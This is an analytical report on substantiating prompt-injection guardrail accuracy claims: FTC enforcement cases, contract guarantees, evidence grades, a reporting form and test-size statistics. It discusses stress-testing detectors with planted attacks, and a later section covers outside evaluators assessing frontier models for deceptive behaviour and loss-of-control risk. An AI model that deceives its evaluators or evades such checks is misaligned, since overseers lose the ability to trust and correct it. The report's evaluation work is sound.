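Under a policy statement the FTC attached to a 1984 decision, a company breaks the law if it advertises an objective claim about a product without a "reasonable basis" for it at the time, even if the claim turns out to be true. Such a claim implies that the company has a basis, and customers would be less likely to rely on the claim if they knew there was none. For example, a vendor that advertises a 99% catch rate in January without testing breaks the law then, and a good test in March showing 99.2% doesn't change that. However, the FTC says that suing over a claim later proved true is often inappropriate.

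How much evidence a company needs depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts consider reasonable. Two of these factors favour a proper test for guardrails, because a false claim can expose customers' records and running stored prompts through a filter is cheap. A vendor that writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove its claim. Approval from an industry body isn't an automatic defence, so a vendor couldn't satisfy the FTC just by showing that its tester followed the AMTSO standard.

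The vendor must have the evidence but doesn't have to publish it. CrowdStrike's 99% figure could meet the rule even though buyers can't check it. The FTC asks companies for their evidence privately and rarely makes an investigation public before it ends, so buyers don't learn which figures it has checked.

In recent orders, the FTC asks for "competent and reliable evidence", defined as tests or other evidence based on professional expertise. Qualified people must have conducted and evaluated it objectively, using methods that the profession generally accepts as accurate and reliable. The last condition is hard to apply to guardrails because, as F5 acknowledged, the industry has no broadly accepted standard for testing them. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the standards for AI performance claims unsettled, but expects them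 to require information about how a model was trained and tested.

### Workado's 98%

Workado's product is the closest of the three to a guardrail, because it also classifies text into two groups. From at least November 2022 until June 2024, the company advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell human writing from AI writing with 98% accuracy, at one point 98.3%. It said it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

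According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Workado, the company hadn't built, trained or tested the model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its 98.3% accuracy figure from their results on academic text, but its customers mostly submitted marketing copy. On a mixture of non-academic human and AI writing, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, an error rate about 15 times what Workado's figure implied.

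The FTC got a number wrong when it announced the case. It said that independent testing had found the model 53% accurate on general-purpose content, but in the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written, non-academic text that the model recognised. If that figure and the 74.5% accuracy figure come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human texts and did much better than guessing, though it missed nearly half of the AI writing. The model's own developers did the testing, so it was independent only of Workado. The case against the 98% claim doesn't depend on either point, because 74.5% is already far below 98%.

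Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 21, 2025, Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order normally lasts 20 years and specifies the records that Workado must keep for any test it relies on, including:

- the test protocol and the reasons for choosing its methods and metrics
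- the test data, where they came from and how many items belong to each class
- any steps taken to keep training data out of the test
- the reasons why the test data suit the product's expected uses
- statistical analyses, such as the four-cell table of right and wrong verdicts

A guardrail vendor that kept such a file could answer most of the questions raised so far about its figure. The list isn't exhaustive, and it doesn't include who labelled the items, so a company could keep every listed record of a test even if the test's source of correct labels was circular.

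Customers won't necessarily see the evidence on file. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector for independent testing. The FTC declined, saying that a company's evidence can include independent testing but that the order was already adequate. The FTC's earlier summary, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), described a requirement that Workado post a statement of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such provision, though its definitions still refer to one. That requirement would have helped buyers more than anything in the final order.

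### IntelliVision's "zero bias"

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software to manufacturers, systems integrators and other large customers, so this case shows that the FTC will act on claims made to businesses. The company claimed on its website that its software had "zero gender or racial bias" and was trained on millions of faces. In presentations to trade customers, it claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market.

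The FTC's *Complaint* against IntelliVision relied partly on NIST's public tests of algorithms the company had submitted. The algorithms' error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and in December 2023 they weren't among the 100 best NIST had tested at recognising that two pictures show the same person. IntelliVision had no tests of its own to support its claims about accuracy and bias. It had trained the software on pictures of about 100,000 people, then generated multiple variants of each. Counting those variants as separate faces is the same mistake as counting 1,000 rewordings of one attack as 1,000 independent test items.

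The FTC's IntelliVision order guards against this. The company must record the number of images in a test, the number of different people in them, and any techniques used to alter the images. It must also keep any information that contradicts the results. The FTC approved the final order 5-0.

Andrew Ferguson, then one of the FTC's five commissioners and now its chairman, argued in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that IntelliVision needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation of "bias" because it had chosen to leave the word undefined. People disagree about what makes software biased, and equal error rates for every group are only one possible test.

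The same argument could apply to a claim about "99% of prompt attacks". A customer could reasonably take the figure to mean 99% of the attacks on its own systems, and a vendor that has tested only easy attacks has no evidence for that. Naming the test set and threshold beside the figure would narrow the claim to something the vendor can support. The argument gives vendors a legal reason to be specific, although Ferguson was writing about one case and nobody has applied it to a guardrail.

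Vendors can also avoid the rule by making much vaguer claims, such as "peace of mind for your AI journey", because it covers only objective claims. "One of the highest accuracy rates on the market" was specific enough to check because NIST had ranked the competitors. A guardrail vendor that made the same claim would still need a basis for it, but the FTC would have no comparable public ranking to test it against.

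### Evolv's scanners and their false alarms

Evolv sells walk-through scanners that use AI to look for weapons, and had installed them in more than 800 schools across 40 US states. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, reduce false alarms and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. The FTC alleged that these claims were false or unsupported.

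The dispute was largely about the scanner's sensitivity setting. In October 2022, an Evolv scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. If that means the scanner flagged half of the harmless people it scanned, a school with 1,000 pupils would have to search about 500 of them every morning and would save little labour. Evolv could perhaps have supported its detection claim at one setting and its convenience claim at another, but schools needed both at the same setting.

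The FTC also objected to Evolv promoting a test report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as validation by a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the test, worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the center's conferences. If a vendor helps edit the results, calling the test independent is false even if the product is accurate.

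Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a court entered the settlement order on December 5, 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false-alarm rates or test results without competent and reliable evidence. It also let some schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 cancel them.

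Schools did not have that right if they had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after starting to use them. The order gives no reason, but the FTC probably assumed that these customers had seen how the product performed. A company that tries a guardrail for a month before buying it may get less sympathy from regulators if it later complains about the advertised figure.

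Evolv estimated that the cancellation right would apply to about 8% of its customers and 4% of its annual recurring revenue, or $3.9 million, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. Schools that cancelled still owed the fees due up to the date of cancellation.

### Late, rare and without refunds

IntelliVision started making its claims in late 2018, and the FTC announced its case six years later. Workado had stopped advertising 98% accuracy 14 months before the final order. During delays like these, a guardrail may go through many versions, and its customers may sign and renew several contracts. As of early December 2026, the FTC appears to have brought no public case against a guardrail vendor.

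The FTC also has limited power to get customers their money back. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the agency can't obtain refunds under the section of the law it later used against Evolv. Even letting Evolv's customers cancel their contracts divided the commissioners. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, objected that the cancellation right rewrote contracts and was effectively a refund. In a separate statement, Ferguson supported the right but said it was at "the very edge" of the FTC's authority.

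The agency's AI policy has since changed, though less for accuracy claims than for other matters. In December 2025, it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, which concerned a feature of the company's AI writing assistant that people might have used to write fake reviews. The FTC's two remaining commissioners both concluded that the order was contrary to the public interest, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach", in which the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that lie about it.

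The votes support that reading. Ferguson backed all three accuracy cases, and the FTC made the Workado order final under his chairmanship, a month after the White House told the agency to review orders that burden AI innovation. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit nevertheless thinks, in *No More Rytr's Block*, that little should be considered safe. Rytr's order was also meant to last for decades but lasted only about a year.

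A misled buyer can't sue under the FTC Act, because only the FTC can enforce it. Many consumer-protection laws don't cover business buyers. The EU's 2006 directive on misleading advertising protects businesses and lets courts or authorities demand evidence for an advertiser's factual claims. But a buyer would have to persuade a court or authority to take up the case.

### What a contract can add

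A buyer with enough bargaining power can have an advertised figure written into the contract as a promise. Without that promise, the buyer may have no claim, because software is commonly sold "as is" under contracts that override anything the seller said earlier. Evolv's school customers had multi-year contracts with no right to cancel, so before the settlement they would have owed the remaining fees even if they had stopped using the scanners.

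Both the vendor and the buyer must be able to test the guarantee. Suppose a vendor guarantees a false-positive rate of no more than 0.2% on the buyer's own messages, and the buyer checks 1,000 harmless ones. A product with a rate of exactly 0.2% would raise two false alarms on average, but five or more about 5% of the time, so a fair contract might count six or more as a breach. A product with twice the guaranteed rate would reach six only 21% of the time. With 10,000 messages, the contract could count 29 or more false alarms as a breach, and the same product would reach that about 97% of the time. The larger test adds little work because the buyer would have to read only the flagged messages.

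Vendors have good reason to refuse a similar promise about the catch rate in live use, since they can't control who attacks the customer or how hard. They can more reasonably guarantee a catch rate on a fixed set of attacks that an outsider has chosen and kept secret. The contract should also give the buyer a useful remedy. A 10% credit on a monthly fee of $5,000 is $500, which is little help to a company that has lost far more to an attack. The right to end the contract without paying the remaining fees would be worth more, and a vendor that believes its figure risks little by agreeing to it.

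Any guarantee also has to apply after updates, because the model tested in March may no longer be in use by June. Buyers could ask for notice of each change and the right to repeat the acceptance test. Long notice periods would be a mistake, because a vendor that has found a new attack should be able to block it the same day. Buyers would still be protected if the vendor notified them at the time of the change and let them return to the previous version for a few weeks.

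An audit clause can give the buyer access to evidence that the FTC requires companies to keep but not to publish. The list in the Workado order would be a reasonable starting point, and the clause could add who labelled the items and how often the labellers disagreed. An outside auditor could inspect any test data that include other customers' messages.

Buyers should also ask for permission to publish their own test results, since some software licences have banned this. The contract could give the vendor two weeks to check the settings before publication, but no right to block it. Without permission to publish, a buyer that finds a guardrail misses a third of test attacks can cancel its own contract, but the next buyer will see only the advertised 99%.

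## What evidence should a buyer or regulator require?

A buyer should give no weight to a percentage without a published test behind it. Before trusting a guardrail with money or private records, the buyer should also see results from an independent test on new attacks and try the guardrail on the buyer's own traffic. The five grades of evidence and the reporting form below are a proposal. No regulator or industry body has adopted them, but most of the rules are based on past problems with guardrails, antivirus products or medical tests.

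### Five grades of evidence

A grade, like a QUADAS-3 rating, applies to one figure rather than a whole product, so a vendor's catch rate and false-positive rate can have different grades.

| Grade | Evidence | Wording it can support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bare statement | "We designed this product to catch prompt injections" (no percentage) |
| 2 | Vendor's own test, with the protocol and data published | "In our own test, version 3.2 caught 558 of 600 attacks and flagged 8 of 19,997 harmless emails" |
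| 3 | Outside test on items the vendor chose | "Laboratory X confirmed that version 3.2 caught 558 of 600 attacks that we selected" |
| 4 | Independent test on unseen items, with the protocol fixed in advance | "In Laboratory X's test, version 3.2 caught 93% of new attacks (95% interval 91–95%) with 0.04% false positives" |
| 5 | Field test on the buyer's traffic, with random checks of unflagged items | "At Company Y in October, version 3.2 flagged 0.04% of harmless emails" |

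CrowdStrike's 99% and Lakera's 0.16% are grade 1 claims, though both may be correct. US law already requires vendors to hold evidence for such figures, so a vendor with a good test on file can reach grade 2 by publishing it. Constellation Network's test of Gate is at grade 2 because Constellation used public datasets and explained its threshold. OpenAI's 98.6% falls just short of grade 2 because the dataset is internal.

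Vendors who object that publishing their attacks would help attackers and give rivals training data could instead publish the protocol and the counts, and let an outsider draw 50 items at random for buyers to read in confidence. If all 50 labels are right, the share of wrong labels in the full set is probably below 6%. This evidence is weaker than full publication, but buyers would at least see how hard the attacks are.

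A grade 3 test rules out miscounting, but the test items may still be too easy or badly labelled. The outside engineer's test of Cylance's samples had this weakness. F5's 98.36% counts as grade 3 until F5 says who chose the attacks. The order of grades 2 and 3 is debatable, since a buyer may learn more from a vendor's test that anyone can inspect than from a laboratory's test on secret items.

Grade 4 requires test items the detector has not seen, because a detector such as PIGuard can do far better on attacks that resemble its training data. The rule that testers fix the protocol in advance comes from the AMTSO standard. Among published guardrail comparisons, Palit and Woods' study probably comes closest to Grade 4, because they wrote their own prompts.

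Grade 5 evidence is the best a buyer can get about its own system, but it is weak evidence about other systems. Protect AI's detector, for example, rarely flagged business emails but flagged most τ-bench tool outputs. A vendor that quotes one customer's result to another should therefore state what kind of traffic the result came from.

No grade supports "stops prompt injection", "up to 99%", or "zero false positives" without the number of items.

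The grade of evidence a buyer needs depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Grade 2 and a short trial are enough for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. A company whose agent can send payments should ask for grade 4 evidence of the catch rate and grade 5 evidence of the false-positive rate. A regulator could require grade 2 for any advertised percentage, which would mostly mean making vendors publish evidence they must already hold. It could require grade 4 only for guardrails that protect things like medical records and payments. It shouldn't require grade 5 from vendors, because they can't produce it without a customer.

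### A one-page reporting form

The form's purpose, taken from medicine's STARD checklist, is to let readers see how a study reached its result. Here it describes a test of Wicket 3.2, a fictional filter for AI assistants that read email.

| Entry | Wicket 3.2 | Why the form asks |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.2.1, frozen September 1, 2026; tested October 5–16 | Cloud guardrails change without any action by the customer |
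| Settings | Defaults, injection filter only, English; skips attachments over 10 MB | Qihoo 360 submitted a configuration that few users had |
| Threshold | 0.80, frozen with the version; "caught" means blocked | Moving the threshold trades misses for false alarms |
| Origin of items | 20,000 emails drawn at random from September traffic at four companies; 600 attacks that the laboratory wrote and planted in copies of those emails | Cylance's samples included harmless files |
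| Labellers and agreement | Attacks known from construction. Two outside reviewers, blind to the verdicts, read all 11 flagged emails mixed with 489 unflagged ones and agreed on 498 of 500 (kappa 0.75) | Gemini labelled both Protect's training data and its test data |
| Training overlap | All items are newer than the product; two of the four companies had supplied earlier training data | PIGuard's developers trained it on half of BIPIA |
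| Catch rate | 558 of 600, or 93% (91–95%); 5 timeouts count as misses | Epic's sepsis figures left out patients without a usable score |
| False-positive rate | 8 of 19,997, or 0.04% (0.017–0.079%) | A zero from 100 items fits a rate of almost 3% |
| Precision | 96% if 1 email in 100 is an attack, 70% if 1 in 1,000, 19% if 1 in 10,000 | The FDA stated antibody tests' precision at one assumed prevalence |
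| Funding | The vendor paid the laboratory a fixed fee before testing | Evolv called a test "fully independent" after allegedly helping to design it |
| Right to publish | The laboratory publishes any result; the vendor had 14 days to dispute labels, disputed three and changed none | Some licences forbid customers to publish tests |
| Redactions | Text of the attacks and emails; no counts | Readers need to know whether the missing evidence matters |

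A buyer can learn more from this form than from a single percentage. Three of the 11 flagged emails were real attacks and eight were false alarms. Those eight include the two emails on which the reviewers disagreed, so counting these two as attacks would leave six false alarms. If six of the eight false alarms came from the two companies that had not supplied training data, that would suggest new customers will see more false alarms, though a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 29% of the time.

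The intervals also make precision uncertain. If one email in 1,000 is an attack, Wicket's precision could range from about 54% to 85%, depending on where the false-positive rate lies within its interval.

The settings entry should name the language and, if the guardrail relies on a general language model, the model. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) reports that guardrails given identical policies in English and Farsi often scored the same material differently. In a workshop with 35 participants, judges that could search the web behaved very differently depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on every run, while GPT-5 Nano averaged one tool call in five runs. The same guardrail product may therefore behave differently if a buyer switches to a cheaper model.

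#### Mozilla.ai's benchmark record

Mozilla.ai already publishes part of such a form for the guardrails its open-source toolkit supports. According to its *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, the record shows whether each score comes from someone else's publication or from Mozilla.ai's own test software, and a separate field marks contamination. The sample entry gives a detector from the company deepset an F1 of 0.91 on deepset's prompt-injection dataset and marks the score as contaminated because deepset trained the detector on that dataset.

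The software treats two scores as comparable only if they share the same dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and test software. An F1 at the best possible threshold therefore can't appear in the same column as an F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5. On BIPIA, Gate's F1 was almost 12 points higher at its best threshold than at 0.5. A missing score appears as a dash, not a zero, which is fairer than ranking products that have no scores, as GuardionAI does.

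The sample entry has no fields for the number of items, a confidence interval, the labellers or the source of funding. Its only metric is F1, which can hide a high false-positive rate. The contamination field depends on somebody knowing what data the developer trained on. Still, that field would have helped readers of Mozilla.ai's own 2025 comparison, which tested PIGuard on BIPIA.

### How many items does a buyer need?

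Suppose a company's assistant handles 200,000 messages a day, and its security team can review at most 100 false alarms a day. The guardrail's false-positive rate can then be at most 100/200,000, or 0.05%. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3/0.0005, or about 6,000, independent harmless messages with no false alarms.

At a rate of exactly 0.05%, the team would get more than 100 false alarms on nearly half of days. To stay within 100 on 95% of days, it can average only about 85 a day, which raises the requirement to roughly 7,000 clean messages.

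A rule that allows no errors also rejects many good products. A guardrail that would raise only 20 false alarms a day has a 45% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the 6,000 messages and failing. A larger test can allow a few errors and still give the same assurance that the false alarm rate is below 0.05%.

| False alarms allowed | Harmless messages needed | Chance of passing for a product with 20 false alarms a day | With 40 a day |
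|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 75% | 43% |
| 2 | 12,600 | 87% | 54% |
| 5 | 21,100 | 98% | 75% |
| 10 | 34,000 | over 99% | 92% |

The larger tests cost little more, because reviewers read only the flagged messages. The company should draw the test messages at random from several weeks of traffic. If they all come from one morning, a single newsletter sent to 3,000 people could make up half of the 6,000-message test.

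Wicket's measured false-alarm rate of 0.04% is below the company's limit of 0.05%, but the test was too small to show that the true rate is also below it. With eight false alarms in 19,997 emails, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is 0.072%, or 144 false alarms a day. If the true rate is 0.04%, the company would need about 290,000 messages, a day and a half of its traffic, for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 0.05%. It could run Wicket silently on a random tenth of its messages for 15 days, then read the flagged ones, of which about 115 would be false alarms.

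#### Telling 95% from 90%

The company should also know how many attacks get through. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, it receives 200 a day. A guardrail that catches 95% misses 10 of them, and one that catches 90% misses 20.

A test with 100 attacks is too small to distinguish a guardrail that catches 90% of attacks from one that catches 95%. If a guardrail catches 95 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from 89% to 98%. With 300 attacks and a pass mark of 279, a product that catches 90% has about a 5% chance of passing, and a product that catches 95% has about a 5% chance of failing. Comparing two products with these catch rates takes about 435 attacks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or fewer if both tend to miss the same attacks.

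All of these numbers assume independent attacks. If a tester makes 10 versions of each attack, and results for versions of the same attack have a correlation of 0.2, the tester needs 84 attacks, or 840 items in total, to match 300 independent attacks.

The company may find that no product passes both tests. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, Jacob and colleagues' PromptShield missed more than half the attacks. It missed far fewer at 0.5%, but that rate would mean about 1,000 false alarms a day on this company's traffic. Liu's catch rates don't help here because they are for a 1% false-positive rate, which would mean about 2,000 false alarms a day. If no product passes, the company would have to hire more reviewers, add a second filter or limit what its assistant can do, and it is better to find this out before signing a contract.

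Small vendors may reasonably object to the cost of testing. If an attack takes 20 minutes to write and check, 300 attacks take 100 hours of skilled work. A shared test, like the one Shuren and Stenzel proposed for antibody kits, would spread that cost. If 50 buyers each paid $2,000, they would raise $100,000 for the test, and a start-up could take it for free.

### Who pays, who chooses and who can redact

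A form can disclose that a vendor paid for a test, but the tester may still hope for repeat business. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently had to set terms for outsiders who assess their models. These assessments differ from guardrail tests because they cover subjects such as deceptive behaviour by unreleased models, and much of the evidence is secret. But they raised the same questions about money, access and publication.

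On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It said evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, set out its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

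| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | Proposed for guardrail tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | METR accepts none for risk assessments | Transluce accepts none; OpenAI covers computing costs | A pooled fund, or else a fixed fee paid before testing |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models and selected evaluations; OpenAI decides on requests for more | The tester chooses every item and lists any request the vendor refused |
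| Redaction | Anthropic decides what falls into agreed categories | OpenAI sees the report first and may request cuts to non-public information | Attack texts and private data only, never counts, versions or thresholds |
| Disclosing the effect | METR may say whether redactions affected its findings | Transluce may say whether they affected its conclusions | The tester must say so |

Anthropic gives outside evaluators more access than OpenAI does. It brought six METR employees into its offices and can't veto their findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Transluce says its access to OpenAI isn't comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive,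 Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

OpenAI's terms contain some useful safeguards. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can appeal to that committee in disputes over access or redactions. It will also report which requests for access OpenAI turned down. Apollo Research's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way.

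Even when an outside assessor has good access, readers may not see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic gave the plausible reason that the redacted information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

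Guardrail vendors have much less reason to redact. A rival can't copy a product by learning that it flagged 8 of 19,997 emails at a threshold of 0.80. The proposal therefore lets vendors redact attack texts and customers' messages but not results. The redactions entry on the form can be as short as the statement at the top of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, nothing the companies redacted was important to the conclusions.

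A vendor may also need time to fix a serious weakness before attackers read about it. A delay of up to 30 days is reasonable if the tester grants it for a specific weakness and then publishes the finding even if the vendor hasn't finished the fix. The 30-day limit is a judgement, and a harder fix might justify a longer delay.

Who should pay for tests is harder to settle. METR relies on donations, and donors are unlikely to pay for tests of commercial email filters. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, but admits that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic aims to publish a proposal on government support for evaluators by December 15, 2026. Until guardrail buyers have a pooled fund, vendors will pay for most tests. A vendor's payment shouldn't lower a test's grade if the vendor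 controls nothing else, but the word "commissioned" should appear next to the figure.

#### Vendors that refuse to take part

Some vendors will refuse or ignore requests for access. Liu had to leave out one detector because its developer, CodeIntegrity, didn't grant access, and most of the vendors that Palit and Woods approached never replied. Testers can sometimes proceed without the vendor's help. METR assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' help, and the list of assessments in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks each one as a partnership or as having no company involvement. A guardrail tester can similarly buy a product as an ordinary customer, if the licence permits testing.

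If that isn't possible, the tester should publish the names of the vendors it invited and say which declined. Readers shouldn't treat a refusal as a bad result, but the vendor's own figure keeps its existing grade. The larger danger is that an honest vendor with a published figure of 93% loses customers to a rival that claims 99% without evidence. A buyer can prevent this by asking every bidder to fill in the same form and treating a blank entry as missing evidence.

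### Retesting after updates

A vendor could object that its product will have changed by the time anyone publishes a result, so each figure should come with the version tested and expire after a year, or sooner if the vendor makes a major change. The one-year limit matches that of AMTSO's certificates for file-scanning engines.

Between full tests, the buyer can rerun its stored messages and planted attacks after each update and check which verdicts changed. Suppose the old version caught 279 of 300 attacks and the new one catches 270, missing 12 that the old version caught and catching 3 that it missed. If the update had made no real difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur only about 4% of the time, so the buyer should ask the vendor what happened.

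This check is better at finding damage than at proving improvement, because a cloud guardrail receives every test message and its vendor could keep the attacks and train on them. A laboratory can test for this by writing 600 attacks at once, using a random 300 in the first test and saving the rest. Suppose the updated product later catches 97% of the old attacks and 90% of the saved ones. The random split means neither batch was harder by design, and the gap is too large to be chance. The vendor has probably trained on the old attacks, so the laboratory should publish the 90% figure.

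### Where the proposal is weakest

The most serious weakness is in the highest grade, where random checks of unflagged messages often fail to reveal missed attacks when attacks are rare. In the example of 200,000 messages a day with 200 attacks, a guardrail that catches 95% lets through 10, or about one in every 20,000 unflagged messages. A reviewer who reads 3,000 unflagged messages will usually find no attacks. That result shows only that the guardrail misses fewer than about 200 attacks a day. Since it caught 190, its catch rate could be anything above 49%.

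Reviewers would have to read 60,000 messages to expect to find even three missed attacks. At a minute each, that takes 1,000 hours. They could save time by reading more of the messages that scored just below the threshold and weighting the results accordingly, but that won't help much with attacks the guardrail scored near zero, which a buyer most needs to know about. A field test can therefore give a precise false-positive rate but, in most companies, only a rough lower limit on the catch rate. The buyer still needs a test with planted attacks, which shows how well the guardrail catches attacks the tester thought of.

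None of the five grades measures how well a guardrail resists a persistent attacker. A buyer with a lot to lose should also pay testers to attack its own system for a fixed number of hours, then report how many attempts succeeded and how long the first success took.
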